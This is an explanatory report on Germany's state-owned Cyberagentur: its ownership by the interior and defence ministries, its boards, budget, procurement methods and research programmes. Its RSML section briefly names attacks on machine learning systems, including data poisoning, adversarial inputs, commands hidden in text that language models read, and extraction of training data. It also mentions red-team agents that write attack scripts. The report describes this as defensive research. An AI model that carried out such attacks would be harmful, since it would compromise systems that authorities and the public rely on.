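# Germany's Cyberagentur and its relations with the BSI, ZITiS, the Bundeswehr and research institutes

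## What the Cyberagentur is and who directs it

The Agentur für Innovation in der Cybersicherheit GmbH, or Cyberagentur, is a company based in Halle, Saxony-Anhalt, and owned solely by the Federal Republic of Germany. It pays universities, research institutes and firms to do high-risk research on cybersecurity. The interior and defence ministries direct it jointly because the research is meant to serve both internal security (the police, domestic intelligence and the protection of civilian networks) and external security, which is mainly the responsibility of the armed forces, the Bundeswehr.

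The federal government decided in 2018 to set up the agency, on the initiative of the two ministries, and founded the company in 2020. According to the Cyberagentur's annual research report, the *Jahresforschungsbericht 2025*, the government had concluded that it must deliberately fund new solutions to keep pace with the threats. The model was DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, founded in 1958. A portrait of the Cyberagentur in the spring 2026 issue of the Austrian Interior Ministry's magazine, *Öffentliche Sicherheit*, attributes DARPA's reputation to its willingness to take risks and tolerate failure. Unlike DARPA, which answers to a single military department, the Cyberagentur answers to two ministries, one of them civilian.

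### What the agency does and what it leaves to others

The Cyberagentur says it identifies, finances and evaluates research whose results should be state of the art in ten to fifteen years. On its home page, it describes its role in German as "Wir lassen erforschen", roughly "we have others do the research".

The agency picks a topic, puts it out to open tender, chooses among the competing concepts and follows the winning projects to the end. Most research funders instead wait for scientists to propose topics. The agency calls its role "Projektträger+". A Projektträger administers research grants for a ministry, and the plus sign stands for the steering that the agency adds. The agency buys much of the work through pre-commercial procurement, in which a public client pays several suppliers to develop rival solutions before any such product is on the market.

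For example, the agency set the task for and pays for a programme to develop a mobile quantum computer, one that could work outside a specialised laboratory. The Cyberagentur's *Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that neQxt demonstrated a first working stage of its machine in August 2026 and showed a model in public that November. Oxford Ionics with Infineon, and Quantum Brilliance with Parity Quantum Computing, worked on other designs under the same programme.

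The agency has no operational role. It does not monitor government networks, warn the public about software flaws, investigate crimes or break into an adversary's systems. It also does not supply police with forensic tools at short notice.

The owners accept that some of the research will fail. Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, who heads the defence ministry's department for innovation and cyber, argued at the November event that a project with a negative result still succeeds, because the ministry then knows it can set the technology aside. Michael Domberg, a department head at the agency, compared its work with that of the Bundeswehr's Cyber Innovation Hub, a unit that brings existing technology into the forces quickly. He said the hub takes things off a shelf, and the agency's job is to make sure the shelf is still full in fifteen years.

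Research managers express this distance from practical use as a technology readiness level, or TRL. NASA devised the scale, and the European Union uses a version of it in its research programmes:

| TRL | What exists at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has observed the basic principle |
| 2 | A concept for a technology |
| 3 | An experiment that proves the concept |
| 4 | A technology that works in the laboratory |
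| 5 | A technology that works in a realistic environment |
| 6 | A demonstration in a realistic environment |
| 7 | A prototype of the whole system in its operational environment |
| 8 | A complete and qualified system |
| 9 | A system proven in operation |

The products on Domberg's shelf are at the upper end of this scale, while the agency's research mostly starts near the lower end. A result at level 4 or 5 still needs funding from another source and several more years before an authority can use it.

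### Owner, money and staff

The Cyberagentur is a GmbH, a limited liability company, which is the usual form for a small or medium-sized German business. The ministries' strongest control over it comes from the state's shareholding. The Cyberagentur's *Corporate Governance Bericht 2024* (2025) names the Federal Republic as sole shareholder and the two ministries as its joint representatives in the shareholders' meeting, so a resolution needs both of them. The meeting decides everything that the law or the articles of association do not reserve for another body. It met nineteen times in 2024, each time without the usual formalities and notice, to settle administrative, commercial and personnel matters. The report does not list the choice of research topics among these matters.

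The Cyberagentur's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), describes the agency as an in-house company of the federal government. In procurement law, this means that the owner controls the company much as it controls its own offices, and may therefore give it work without a tender. The entry lists economic activity as the agency's main source of finance in 2025 and records no public grant above 10,000 euros, which suggests that the government pays the agency for services rather than subsidising it.

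Although the Cyberagentur is a state company, it also lobbies parliament and the government on a modest scale and appears in a lobby register. In 2025 it spent between 90,001 and 100,000 euros on this work, which took up three quarters of one full-time post. It wants the governing coalition's planned law on freedom to innovate to make research with both civilian and military uses easier.

The agency has about 80 million euros a year for research programmes. The figure appears in its annual research report for 2025, in the Cyberagentur's *About us* as it stood in February 2026, and in the Austrian portrait of March and April 2026. These sources are hardly independent, since the Austrian ministry had little reason to do its own accounting. The figure is the amount the agency makes available, which may differ from what contractors received in a given year.

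The Cyberagentur started with about 20 staff and had 100 according to the 2025 report, 114 in February 2026 and 116 according to the Austrian article. They work mostly in Halle. A project office in Dresden, which opened on 18 June 2026 according to the Cyberagentur's *Press*, handles research on trustworthy supply chains for hardware and software.

Sources agree less on the number of programmes. The agency reported awarding 14 since its founding, with an average length of four to five years, while the figure in the Austrian article is eight. By November 2026 the agency's home page listed 28, including an ideas competition, so that count probably includes smaller projects and some that have only just begun.

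### The management and the two boards

The company has two managing directors. Christian Hummert has been research director since October 2021. Bettina Bubnys, whom the shareholder appointed to succeed Daniel Mayer, has run the commercial side since 1 August 2025. The ministries set the company's goals. The directors turn these into concrete aims and choose the strategy for reaching them, which gives them considerable freedom over what to study. The latest strategy covers 2026 to 2030.

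According to the lobby register, Hummert headed a digital forensics division until September 2021, either in the interior ministry, which is one of the agency's owners, or in an authority under it. He remains a civil servant on leave, and his years at the agency count towards his state pension.

A supervisory board of eight members oversees the directors. The Cyberagentur's governance report sets out who proposes the members, and the agency's web page *Supervisory Board* (2024), last updated in January 2026, lists them by name.

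| Who proposes or sends them | Member | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Claudia Thamm, chair | Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned security printer |
| Federal government | Susanne Schmidt-Radefeldt, deputy chair | Defence ministry |
| Federal government | Simone Hartmann | Finance ministry |
| Bundestag | Wolfgang Hellmich | Member of parliament |
| Bundestag | Jens Lehmann | Member of parliament |
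| Interior and defence ministries together | Jessica Steinberger | Mannheim University of Applied Sciences |
| Employees' side | Markus Sonntag | Staff council of the Bundeswehr's procurement office (BAAINBw) |
| Employees' side | Michael Arenz | Staff council of the interior ministry's procurement office |

Christian Mrugalla, an interior ministry official, chaired the board until his term ended in 2024. Thamm, a manager at the Bundesdruckerei, succeeded him after the federal cabinet confirmed her, as the Cyberagentur (2025) announced that February. Since then, the board has included a defence ministry official but, judging by the published list, none from the interior ministry. The change probably matters less than it appears to, because the interior ministry still has an equal say in the shareholders' meeting. Unusually, the two employee representatives come from the ministries' procurement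 offices rather than the agency's own workforce.

The board checks whether the directors act lawfully and spend sensibly. It examines the annual accounts, and the directors need its approval before making certain transactions. In 2024 the board met four times, and its audit committee, chaired by Hellmich, met three times. The directors speak with the board's chair or deputy chair at least once a month.

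These are ordinary powers for a German supervisory board, but some of the agency's internal controls were missing or incomplete at the end of 2024. It had no separate internal audit, and the directors did that job themselves because, according to the governance report, the company is small. The system for monitoring compliance was unfinished, and a special audit of risk and compliance management, which the board had recommended, was delayed until 2025. An outside firm did certify the 2024 accounts and looked in particular at whether the agency had obeyed procurement law, the most important check for a body that mainly awards contracts.

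The scientific advisory board is a different kind of body. It advises the shareholder and the directors on research questions and decides nothing. This is where the authorities that might use the results have their seats. The Cyberagentur's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), also a web page from January 2026 in its latest version, lists twelve people:

- Claudia Plattner, president of the BSI, and Wilfried Karl, president of ZITiS
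- Vetter for the defence ministry, and Major General Jürgen Setzer, deputy head of the Bundeswehr's cyber and information service
- Claudia Eckert, who directs the Fraunhofer institute for applied and integrated security (AISEC)
- the rectors of the universities of Halle and Leipzig, and a computer scientist from the Free University of Berlin
- three company managers and a lawyer who works on digital evidence

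The BSI, ZITiS and the Bundeswehr's cyber service are represented on the advisory board but not on the supervisory board, whose only link to the Bundeswehr is the staff council member from its procurement office. Fraunhofer has one seat on the advisory board. It had two until February 2024, when Peter Martini of the Fraunhofer institute FKIE left, along with Torsten Holz of the CISPA research centre for information security. Neither board includes anyone from DFKI or the Bundeswehr universities.

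Members of the advisory board differ in their influence. Vetter is a senior official in a ministry that represents the agency's owner, so the directors have reason to listen to him regardless of the board's formal powers. Plattner and Karl head authorities at the same level of the hierarchy as the agency, so they can only try to persuade the directors.

### The authorities and institutes around the agency

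The Federal Office for Information Security, or BSI, is Germany's civilian cybersecurity authority and belongs to the interior ministry's portfolio. Its work is protective. The BSI Act charges it with defending the federal government's information technology, setting security standards, certifying products, supervising operators of critical infrastructure and warning the public. The federal ministry for digital affairs now also has a stake in the BSI's work on the security of the federal administration's own systems. The ministry's organisation chart of May 2026 shows a federal chief information security officer "im BSI", with Plattner's name beneath (BMDS 2026). The digital ministry does not help direct the Cyberagentur.

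ZITiS, the Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector, researches and develops tools for the federal police forces and the domestic intelligence service. The interior ministry set it up by decree in Munich in 2017. Its fields include digital forensics, intercepting telecommunications and breaking encryption. It has no power to investigate or intercept communications itself, and the authorities that use its tools must have a legal basis for doing so. ZITiS and the BSI answer to the same ministry, but their interests can conflict because the BSI may want to close a software flaw that an investigator would like to use.

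The Bundeswehr cyber command (Kommando Cyber- und Informationsraum, KdoCIR) is a military command under the defence ministry. It leads the service that runs and protects the armed forces' networks, gathers military intelligence, conducts electronic warfare and can operate against an opponent's systems. The constitution provides for armed forces for defence and allows their use inside Germany only within narrow limits, so the command cannot simply take over when a civilian authority is attacked. BMVg's *Der Organisationsbereich Cyber- und Informationsraum (OrgBer CIR)* (2021), a background paper by the command's press office, nevertheless presents the service as part of the state's overall security provision.

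Three kinds of research institution also recur in the agency's work. Fraunhofer is an association of more than 70 applied research institutes, funded partly by contracts with industry and the state. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, is a non-profit company with shareholders from industry and science. The Bundeswehr universities in Hamburg and Munich, which are under the defence ministry, educate officers and do research.

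The Cyberagentur has no authority over any of these bodies, and none of them owns a share in it. *Akteure und Zuständigkeiten in der deutschen Cybersicherheitspolitik* (Herpig and Beigel, 2020), a map of German cybersecurity bodies, distinguishes several kinds of tie between organisations, including seconded staff, advisory board seats, funding and formal supervision. The BSI, ZITiS and the cyber service have advisory seats at the agency, and it may fund research institutions under contract. Only the ministries exercise supervision. If the agency and the BSI disagreed about a programme, neither could overrule the other. The dispute would go to the interior ministry, which would need the defence ministry's agreement before the two could instruct the agency as its owner.

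## How the BSI, ZITiS and the Bundeswehr shape the research and receive its results

The BSI, ZITiS and the Bundeswehr cannot give the Cyberagentur orders, so their influence depends on how the agency consults them and what it hands over when the research ends. German officials use the term Bedarfsträger, or end-user authority, for a public body whose needs the research should serve. In its annual report, the Cyberagentur names the BSI, ZITiS, the police and the Bundeswehr as examples and says it involves them early so that research questions fit practical needs.

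### From a need to a research programme

The Cyberagentur's slide deck *Präsentation Kurzvorstellung* (2026) divides the agency's topics into demand and supply. Demand topics come from needs agreed with end-user authorities and take priority. Supply topics come from needs the agency identifies through its own trend analysis. The slides do not explain how an authority submits a need, or who decides when the police and the armed forces want different things.

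The agency describes its trend analysis in much more detail. According to the annual report, a team whose backgrounds range from neuroscience to international law and art history reads research databases, press reports and industry studies, and meets monthly to judge which developments could matter for security. The team also analyses scientific publications with software. A rise in the number of papers suggests an active field, and a country that publishes more than its expected share on a subject may be taking the lead in it. New combinations of keywords can show that researchers have begun to use a technology in a new setting.

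The team uses this material to build scenarios in workshops with outside experts, some of them from the military, and draws new research questions from the discussions. The armed forces can therefore influence the agency's topics through this trend analysis as well as through formal consultation.

The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI) advises the federal government. In *Sicherheitsrelevante Forschung und Innovation* (2026), a chapter of its yearly report, it argues that identifying security research needs only within individual ministries, companies or other bodies no longer suits the security situation. It supports the German science council's proposal for a confidential forum of researchers, ministries, the Bundeswehr, the police and companies. The criticism concerns federal research funding in general and applies only partly to the Cyberagentur, since two ministries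 already direct the agency and it also looks for topics itself.

Once it has a topic, the agency asks outsiders to comment on its plans. The Cyberagentur's *Negative trust architectures to defend against insider attacks* (2026) invited companies, start-ups, universities and research institutions to help refine a planned programme called Ne-Trust through an online survey open until 8 April 2026. Many of these organisations could later bid for the work, so potential suppliers have a public chance to influence a programme before the tender. The announcement does not describe what the end-user authorities contribute at this stage.

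Another planned programme, AkoS, probably grew out of the Cyberagentur's own analysis. The agency's 2025 annual report describes how operators connect older systems that were not designed for networking, then have to update and recertify them at considerable expense. In May 2026, *Aktualisierung und Zerfitizierung komplexer Systeme (AkoS)* (2026), the agency's notice in the EU's procurement journal, announced research into faster ways to update and recertify complex systems. An authority may have raised the same problem, but the notice does not name one.

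### HSK and the forensic programmes

HSK, the agency's first large research programme, deals with existential risks from cyberspace in "safety-critical and defence-relevant scenarios" (translated from its German title). It is meant to help defenders of critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport networks, prevent, detect and respond to attacks. It also covers attribution, which means establishing who was behind an attack.

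The agency organised HSK as a competition. Three projects began their research on 1 September 2023, and on 20 August 2024 their teams presented their concepts to experts and end users from internal and external security. The Cyberagentur (2024) announced that September that a jury had chosen two of the three projects to continue. Each can receive up to 10 million euros for a research phase that lasts until August 2027.

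The University of Magdeburg leads ATTRIBUT, which studies malware that hides data inside harmless-looking data, a technique called steganography. Attackers can use it to smuggle malware into a network, send it commands and take stolen data out without attracting attention. The researchers are describing the hiding methods, adding them to the models that forensic investigators use, and measuring how often such malware occurs. They also model detection and response in a laboratory.

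The University of Hamburg leads SOVEREIGN, which is developing a defence platform for infrastructure whose operators do not know all of its components. The platform follows the zero-trust principle, under which no device or user is trusted just because it is inside the network. It uses open software and hardware and monitors many parts of a network at once. Artificial intelligence helps detect and attribute complex attacks, and the platform should also estimate how much an ongoing attack could damage the operator's business.

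The jury rejected MANTRA, a project led by the company asvin. Gerald Walther, who heads the agency's work on protecting critical infrastructure, said that asvin and its subcontractors could use their results to bid for other research contracts, possibly with the agency.

According to Walther, the two winners persuaded the jury with their scientific ambition and their possible usefulness to end-user authorities. The agency did not name the jurors, and in its announcement it mentioned the end users only as part of the audience, so it is unclear whether anyone from the BSI, ZITiS or the Bundeswehr had a vote.

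The two projects also differ in who would use them. The operators of power or transport networks, many of them private companies, would have to run a platform like SOVEREIGN. The BSI could recommend such a platform to the operators it supervises, but it would not be the main user. ATTRIBUT is closer to the authorities' own work, because police investigators, the intelligence services and the cyber command all need to know who is behind an attack.

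The agency's other example of operational needs feeding into research is the programme Forensische Digitalisate (Forensic Digital Copies). The annual report describes it only as work on legally sound forensic methods. ZITiS, which works on digital forensics, and the police are the obvious users, but the report does not name the authority that asked for the programme.

The report describes in more detail a related programme on the forensics of intelligent systems. If a self-driving car crashes, investigators must find out whether the cause was a technical defect, the driver, badly programmed software or outside manipulation, such as a sticker on a road sign that misleads the car. This is harder when the system keeps learning after it leaves the factory. The programme's aim is to find methods for reconstructing such a system's decisions well enough for use in court.

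According to its slides, the agency gives the results to the federal government at the end of a project. It secures ownership or co-ownership of patents, or broad rights to use the results, so that others can develop them further under licence. The results can be published unless secrecy rules prevent it. The slides name no authority responsible for testing a result, paying for its further development or explaining why the authority does not want it.

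### The record for each authority

The agency's annual report for 2025 and the announcement of its new strategy mention no cooperation agreement with the BSI, ZITiS or the Bundeswehr, no staff exchanges, no seats for these authorities on evaluation panels, and no research result that one of them has used. Some arrangements may exist without publicity, especially in security work, and the lack of adopted results is unsurprising for a young agency with such a long time horizon. Still, the agency's claim that its research reaches the authorities is so far based mostly on plans and meetings.

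Apart from its president's advisory seat, the BSI's clearest link to the agency is geographical. Before choosing a site for its Dresden project office, the agency surveyed the region's strengths and included the BSI's branch in nearby Freital, which opened in 2021. Both offices work on consumer protection, digital identities and secure supply chains. The Freital branch also covers mobile network security, and the Dresden office also covers trustworthy communication. This overlap makes cooperation easy, but it also means that two federal bodies work on similar subjects in the same area.

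The 2026 bill to widen the powers of the BSI and the federal police forces may change the BSI's needs. With more powers to act against attacks, the BSI would have more use for research on detection and response, such as HSK.

ZITiS has worked with the agency more visibly. The Cyberagentur's *SIC!2025 demonstrates the innovative power of research and the state* (2025) describes a symposium that the two organised with the Bundeswehr cyber command in Halle on 15 May 2025. Hummert, the agency's research director, opened it with Karl of ZITiS and Setzer of the cyber command. About 250 invited guests heard more than 40 speakers on subjects such as mobile quantum computers, brain-computer interfaces and drones. The agency's contractors presented their work at stands, and the Bundeswehr Planning Office ran a security policy simulation. The organisers plan the next symposium for 2027.

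The event brought researchers together with people who might use their results. It also gave ZITiS and the cyber command a say in a public programme. In its account of the event, the agency mentions no resulting project or agreement. The BSI was not one of the hosts.

The Bundeswehr has also offered the agency a place at its new innovation centre in Erding, near Munich. When the centre opened on 2 February 2026, defence minister Boris Pistorius said that both the Cyber Innovation Hub and the Cyberagentur would be represented there. The Cyberagentur (2026) reported that its commercial director, Bubnys, had spoken to him about a liaison office, which was still only planned at the time. The office is meant to help the agency identify research questions with the Bundeswehr early and bring results into use faster.

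Erding could suit a liaison office because the centre there brings soldiers, military researchers and civilian firms together to develop and test technology. The office would give the Bundeswehr regular contact with the agency's staff. The agency has announced nothing similar for the BSI or ZITiS, so the Bundeswehr may gain an advantage in day-to-day consultation, even though the interior and defence ministries have equal rights as owners.

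### From a laboratory result to a usable product

The agency normally funds research only up to TRL 4, the laboratory stage. If the Magdeburg researchers developed a reliable laboratory method for finding malware hidden in images, a police force could not simply install it. Someone would first have to turn it into software that can handle real network traffic, check how often it raises false alarms and make sure its findings stand up in court, and then maintain it for years.

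Other public bodies cover only some of these stages of development. The federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, funds projects at TRL 3 to 7, according to EFI. It began as a civilian agency, but a law that took effect at the end of 2023 gave it more freedom and allowed it to work on non-civilian uses as well. EFI nevertheless considers it poorly equipped at present to promote breakthrough innovations for the Bundeswehr.

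Even a more mature result from the Cyberagentur could fail to find a buyer under the Bundeswehr's current procurement practices. EFI found that the Bundeswehr's purchasing office aims mainly for the lowest price and legal certainty, and that knowledge of new technology enters the process too late. EFI recommends a separate unit for buying innovative products, closely linked to the centre in Erding.

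The agency's own response is its strategy for 2026 to 2030. According to the Cyberagentur's *Strategy 2026-2030 sets a new benchmark*, it can now fund research up to TRL 5 or 6, the stages of realistic tests and demonstrations, where a programme requires it. The strategy also makes transfer a binding part of the agency's mandate, with new platforms and procedures for passing findings to state bodies. The agency also wants its own testing environment to assess technologies and demonstrators independently.

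Independent tests would be useful to an authority that would otherwise have to rely on the contractor's claims, although the agency would not be a wholly neutral judge because it chose and paid for the projects. The agency must transfer its results, but the BSI, ZITiS and the Bundeswehr are not obliged to adopt them. Even a project that reaches TRL 6 ends before a prototype is demonstrated in an operational environment, and the announcement of the strategy does not mention money for the remaining steps.

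EFI's 2026 report supports a move in the same direction. It recommends giving the agency more freedom to act quickly and widening its mandate so that it can fund follow-up projects at higher readiness levels, but does not specify which levels. For breakthrough innovations in defence as a whole, EFI prefers an expanded SPRIND or a new national agency, because the Cyberagentur deals only with cybersecurity and concentrates on early research.

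The agency welcomed the recommendation. Its *EFI report recommends* (2026) went further and raised the idea of a "Freedom Act" for the agency to speed up decisions, contracts and funding. The agency also interpreted the report as support for taking follow-up projects to the application stage, which is more than EFI wrote. EFI is a more independent source than the agency, although its chairman, Uwe Cantner, gave a keynote speech at the 2025 symposium in Halle.

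### Does the agency duplicate other bodies' work?

Before the Cyberagentur was founded, Thomas Reinhold, a fellow at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, pointed out that the interior and defence ministries had recently set up ZITiS and the Cyber Innovation Hub for similar purposes. In *Neue Cyberagentur*, Reinhold (2019) noted that the research fields of the three organisations were not supposed to overlap, but that the government planned no explicit cooperation between them. Since the other two already covered much of the research, he suspected that the new agency would concentrate on ways to spy on or disrupt foreign computer systems. He called for a clearer division of tasks and more support for civilian, defensive technology.

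Some of these concerns have proved less serious than he expected. ZITiS and the agency have since organised an event together, and HSK is defensive research. The bodies also work at different stages and for different clients:

| Body | Whom it serves | Stage of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberagentur | Internal and external security | TRL 1 to 4, in some cases 5 or 6 |
| ZITiS | Federal police forces and domestic intelligence | Research and development of tools |
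| Cyber Innovation Hub | Bundeswehr | Existing technology for quick use |
| SPRIND | Originally civilian innovation, now also dual-use projects | TRL 3 to 7 |

The boundary with ZITiS remains the least clear, because both bodies commission or conduct research on digital forensics. The agency usually defends itself by pointing to its long time horizon, which is reasonable as long as its projects stop in the laboratory. This defence weakens as the agency moves towards realistic tests and demonstrators to close the gap between research and use, because that brings it closer to work that ZITiS, the hub and SPRIND already do. A public agreement on who takes over a project, and when, would answer much of the criticism.

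The news site netzpolitik.org, on its topic page *Schlagwort*, reports that the federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, questioned the point of the Cyberagentur in a highly critical secret report around the agency's launch. The Bundesrechnungshof's *Cybersicherheit* (2025), a restricted report to the Bundestag's budget committee, criticised the wider federal cybersecurity system, counting 77 bodies and describing a "jungle" of institutions and responsibilities. Audits had found that some bodies cooperated poorly or not at all. The auditors warned that without a review of the whole system, the government risked paying for duplicate structures and duplicate work.

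The summary of the 2025 report calls for a leaner system but does not propose merging specific research bodies. It does not name the Cyberagentur, so it is not evidence that this agency in particular duplicates the work of others. The agency would still find it hard to meet the auditors' demand that the government fund only measures that demonstrably improve cybersecurity, because research for the late 2030s may show little benefit for years and will sometimes fail.

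The interior and digital ministries replied that much of the divided responsibility for critical infrastructure comes from European rules. The auditors answered that the ministries had not addressed the audit's main recommendations.

The question of overlap has since come to involve the research ministry, which does not own the agency. In February 2026 the ministry published an outline of a new federal programme for cybersecurity research, promising to draw on the Cyberagentur's expertise and involve a group of outside experts. In its reply of 13 March, the Cyberagentur (2026) welcomed the plan and listed the fields where it and others were already active, including trustworthy AI, quantum-resistant cryptography, secure supply chains and the protection of critical infrastructure.

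The length of the list shows how much the ministry's programme could overlap with existing work. The agency asked for an early decision on roles, responsibilities and handovers between institutions, and Hummert called on the government to avoid duplicate structures. The reply does not mention ZITiS or the Cyber Innovation Hub, the two bodies in Reinhold's original objection.

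## How Fraunhofer, DFKI and universities work for the agency

The Cyberagentur pays research institutes under contract, so they owe it agreed results, such as reports, software or prototypes. German research institutes usually receive public money as grants instead. A ministry or research foundation covers some or all of a project's cost, and the institute accounts for its spending and publishes what it finds.

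The agency therefore supervises its contractors more closely than most funders do. Science|Business, a research policy news service, reports in *Inside Germany's digital sovereignty agency* that agency staff check on each team online once a month and meet it in person every quarter. They end projects that make too little progress.

The agency co-owns the results, which also gives it a veto over their use abroad. Some teams worry that this will put off venture capital investors. Hummert, the agency's research director, told Science|Business that the prospect of German state contracts matters more to a start-up. His answer applies less to a university or a Fraunhofer institute, which earns money from an invention mainly by licensing it and may need the agency's consent for a foreign licence.

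Secrecy can also hinder publication, and some projects are so sensitive that the agency does not disclose them. This matters most to doctoral students, because German universities require them to publish their dissertations. Before hiring someone, an institute has to know whether a topic is open enough for a doctorate.

### How the agency buys research

The agency chooses contractors through public competitions, but much of this buying falls outside procurement law in the strict sense. In a notice on TED (2025), the EU's procurement journal, the agency invoked the research and development exemption in section 116 of Germany's competition act. The exemption does not apply if the client pays the whole cost and keeps the results exclusively for its own use. Sharing ownership of the results with the contractor therefore probably helps the agency qualify.

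This gives the agency considerable freedom to design its own competitions. It also means a losing bidder probably cannot complain to the tribunals that review ordinary public contracts. Under the same notice, contractors may do the work only in EU member states and certain other countries.

The European Commission introduced pre-commercial procurement in 2007, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, and the agency was the first to use it in Germany. Hummert recalls that the Bundeswehr's procurement office at first told the agency this would be illegal. The office now asks the agency for training.

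HSK, the programme on existential risks from cyberspace, was the Cyberagentur's first pre-commercial procurement, according to its announcement at the time. A 2022 Cyberagentur tender, apparently for HSK, used an open procedure, in which any interested organisation can bid. Forensic Digital Copies is also a pre-commercial procurement, which the agency planned in two stages. The first is to develop a common format for the copies, and the second is to test ways to recalculate and validate the information in them.

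For Robust and Secure Machine Learning (RSML), the agency followed the model of a negotiated procedure, according to the Cyberagentur's *Robust and Secure Machine Learning (RSML)* (2024). In this procedure, the client first selects suitable applicants and then negotiates with them over their bids. Two more recent pre-commercial procurements follow other models. A programme on disinformation in virtual reality follows an innovation partnership, according to TED (2026), and TED's *Software Security Score (3S)* describes a competitive dialogue, in which the client discusses possible solutions with bidders before they make final offers.

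The agency announced the contracts for two other large programmes, ÖvIT on trustworthy IT and Forensics of Intelligent Systems (FIS), without naming the procurement procedure. FIS resembles a pre-commercial procurement because the agency reduced the number of competitors in stages. ÖvIT is harder to classify because its contractors work on different problems instead of competing to solve the same one.

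### RSML: a competition to protect AI systems

The Cyberagentur (2023) invited universities, research institutes, companies and start-ups to compete in RSML, which it called its largest programme on AI security so far. A machine learning system learns from examples rather than following instructions that a programmer has written, so its developers often cannot predict how it will react to an unusual input. Attackers can take advantage of this in several ways:

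- They can plant misleading examples in the training data, which is known as data poisoning.
- They can alter an input, such as an image, so that the system misclassifies it.
- They can hide commands in text that a language model will read.
- They can question a model in ways that make it reveal its training data.

The security authorities have practical reasons to worry about these attacks. The Cyberagentur's *Robust and Secure Machine Learning for Security and Defense-Relevant Systems (RSML)* mentions drone reconnaissance, disinformation detection and tactical situation reports as uses of AI by security organisations. The agency wants the output of such systems to stay within defined limits even when visibility is poor, the network fails or an enemy interferes.

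Bidders could work on five areas: checking the quality of training data automatically, proving mathematically how a model will behave, building models safely into larger systems, combining neural networks with AI that follows explicit rules, and verifying security throughout a system's life. The agency says it is uncertain whether these aims can be achieved, so paying for several approaches at once is sensible.

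| Phase | Work | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from April 2023 | Short concepts | 11 |
| 2, six months | Detailed concepts | 5 |
| 3, December 2024 to November 2025 | Protecting training data | 3 |
| 4, announced in January 2026 | Protecting the training process | 3 at the start |
| 5 | Further research | Up to 3 |
| 6 | Test in a realistic environment | 1 |

When phase 3 began, the Cyberagentur said the budget for phases 2 to 5 was 25 million euros. In January 2026 it described the same sum as the total for the programme, so it is unclear whether phase 6 will cost extra. The agency has not published each team's share.

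According to the Cyberagentur's *Competition for secure machine learning enters phase 2*, the agency's own researchers sat on the first-round jury with one outside member each from the BSI and the Bundeswehr's centre for digitalisation and cyber capabilities. The agency said this cooperation would continue in later phases. These two end-user authorities can therefore influence which institutes stay in the competition, but the agency's annual report does not mention this influence.

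#### The three teams

The agency has described the three teams' approaches without naming their members. One team is developing a modular toolkit with new ways to measure whether a machine learning system is secure. It is meant to guide developers and assess their work throughout the process, so that they notice weaknesses before the system goes into use.

Another team is working on AI agents that attack and defend, roles that security experts call the red team and the blue team. In RSML, the agents test both the systems that need protection and the AI that protects them. The Cyberagentur explains in its annual report how language models in general could take these roles. A red model could gather information about a target and write realistic attack scripts, while a blue model could watch network traffic and suggest countermeasures such as firewall changes.

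The remaining team is building a framework that covers a system's whole life cycle. It begins with a threat model, which systematically lists what could go wrong and who might cause it. The framework's central interface is an "RSML Operations Center."

This last team is probably the group that Eviden, an Atos technology company, announced in March 2025, three months after phase 3 began (Eviden, 2025). Eviden leads the project, and its partners are DFKI and the Fraunhofer institutes FKIE, AISEC, IAIS and FOKUS. They too are developing a "holistic" framework with a threat model, which covers the physical system and every stage of the software's life and should work with any type of data. Eviden does not mention the agency or RSML, so the link is an inference from the similar descriptions and the timing.

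Eviden's example shows why the training data need protection. An authority might use AI to find signs of an attack in more data than its analysts could read. If someone has poisoned the data the system learned from, it may miss the attack.

DFKI's *TrustML* describes the same project and lists the Atos Group as its funder. Professor Sonntag of DFKI calls the planned result the first interactive machine learning system with end users in cybersecurity for Germany's digital sovereignty. If the project is part of RSML, the federal government is paying for DFKI's work through a company, which DFKI's page does not mention.

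#### Progress so far

The Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire* (2026) reported that phase 3 had ended successfully and that all three teams would continue. It gave no measurements, such as how many poisoned examples the tools detect or how much accuracy a protected model loses. Its account of what the teams had produced closely follows the agency's description of their plans a year earlier. Its main finding, that AI needs tamper-proof data, was already the reason for funding the work.

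The agency may have better evidence in unpublished evaluations. It had reason to keep all three teams if each was still promising, but outsiders cannot tell whether the phase was a demanding test.

Phase 4 moves from the data to the training process, where teams try to block attacks, including any that use poisoned data. After another evaluation at the end of the phase, the agency may drop one or more teams. The winner will eventually test its work on a real application for internal or external security, but its design will still be only a laboratory prototype, at TRL 4.

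### Different positions in a project

ÖvIT is the agency's second-largest research programme. On 20 January 2025, the agency signed five contracts for it, worth around 42 million euros over four years (Cyberagentur, 2025). It had first commissioned five preliminary studies to establish the state of the art.

The contractors work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware does what its specification requires. Ordinary tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers can receive about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs, far too many to test. A proof can cover every pair at once because it is based on the program's rules.

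A verified program can still be insecure if its specification omits a danger. Such a proof also depends on assumptions, for instance that the processor running the software works correctly. Formal verification takes specialist skill, and one of the programme's aims is to make the methods easier to use.

DFKI's site in Bremen leads one of the five projects, PROTECT. Its six subcontractors are the universities of Aachen, Kaiserslautern and Lübeck, two companies, and the German computing society. As the main contractor, DFKI is responsible to the agency for the whole project, including the subcontractors' work.

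The Barkhausen Institut in Dresden leads Formula-V, and Fraunhofer AISEC is one of five subcontractors, alongside the technical universities of Berlin and Dresden and two companies. A subcontractor has less to administer, but it depends on the main contractor for its money and has less say over the direction of the work.

Companies from New Zealand, the Netherlands and Munich lead the other three projects. Two of these further develop seL4, a small operating-system core that is already formally verified. Its code is public, so specialists can judge its security for themselves, which makes secrecy less of an obstacle than in other security research.

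#### Forensics of Intelligent Systems

On 9 December 2025, the agency signed the contracts for FIS, its programme on the forensics of AI systems. The Cyberagentur's *Making AI legally compliant* (2025) gives the example of software that ranks job applicants. If someone has manipulated its training data to disadvantage certain groups, an investigator needs a reliable way to prove it.

Fraunhofer AISEC and IAIS work on the EMAS-AI project with Atos, the University of Cologne and the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences. The project deals with systems that analyse images and video and continue to learn while in use. The researchers will attack existing models in a simulated environment and investigate which traces the attacks leave and which of those have legal value. They will also adapt the algorithms to detect manipulation earlier.

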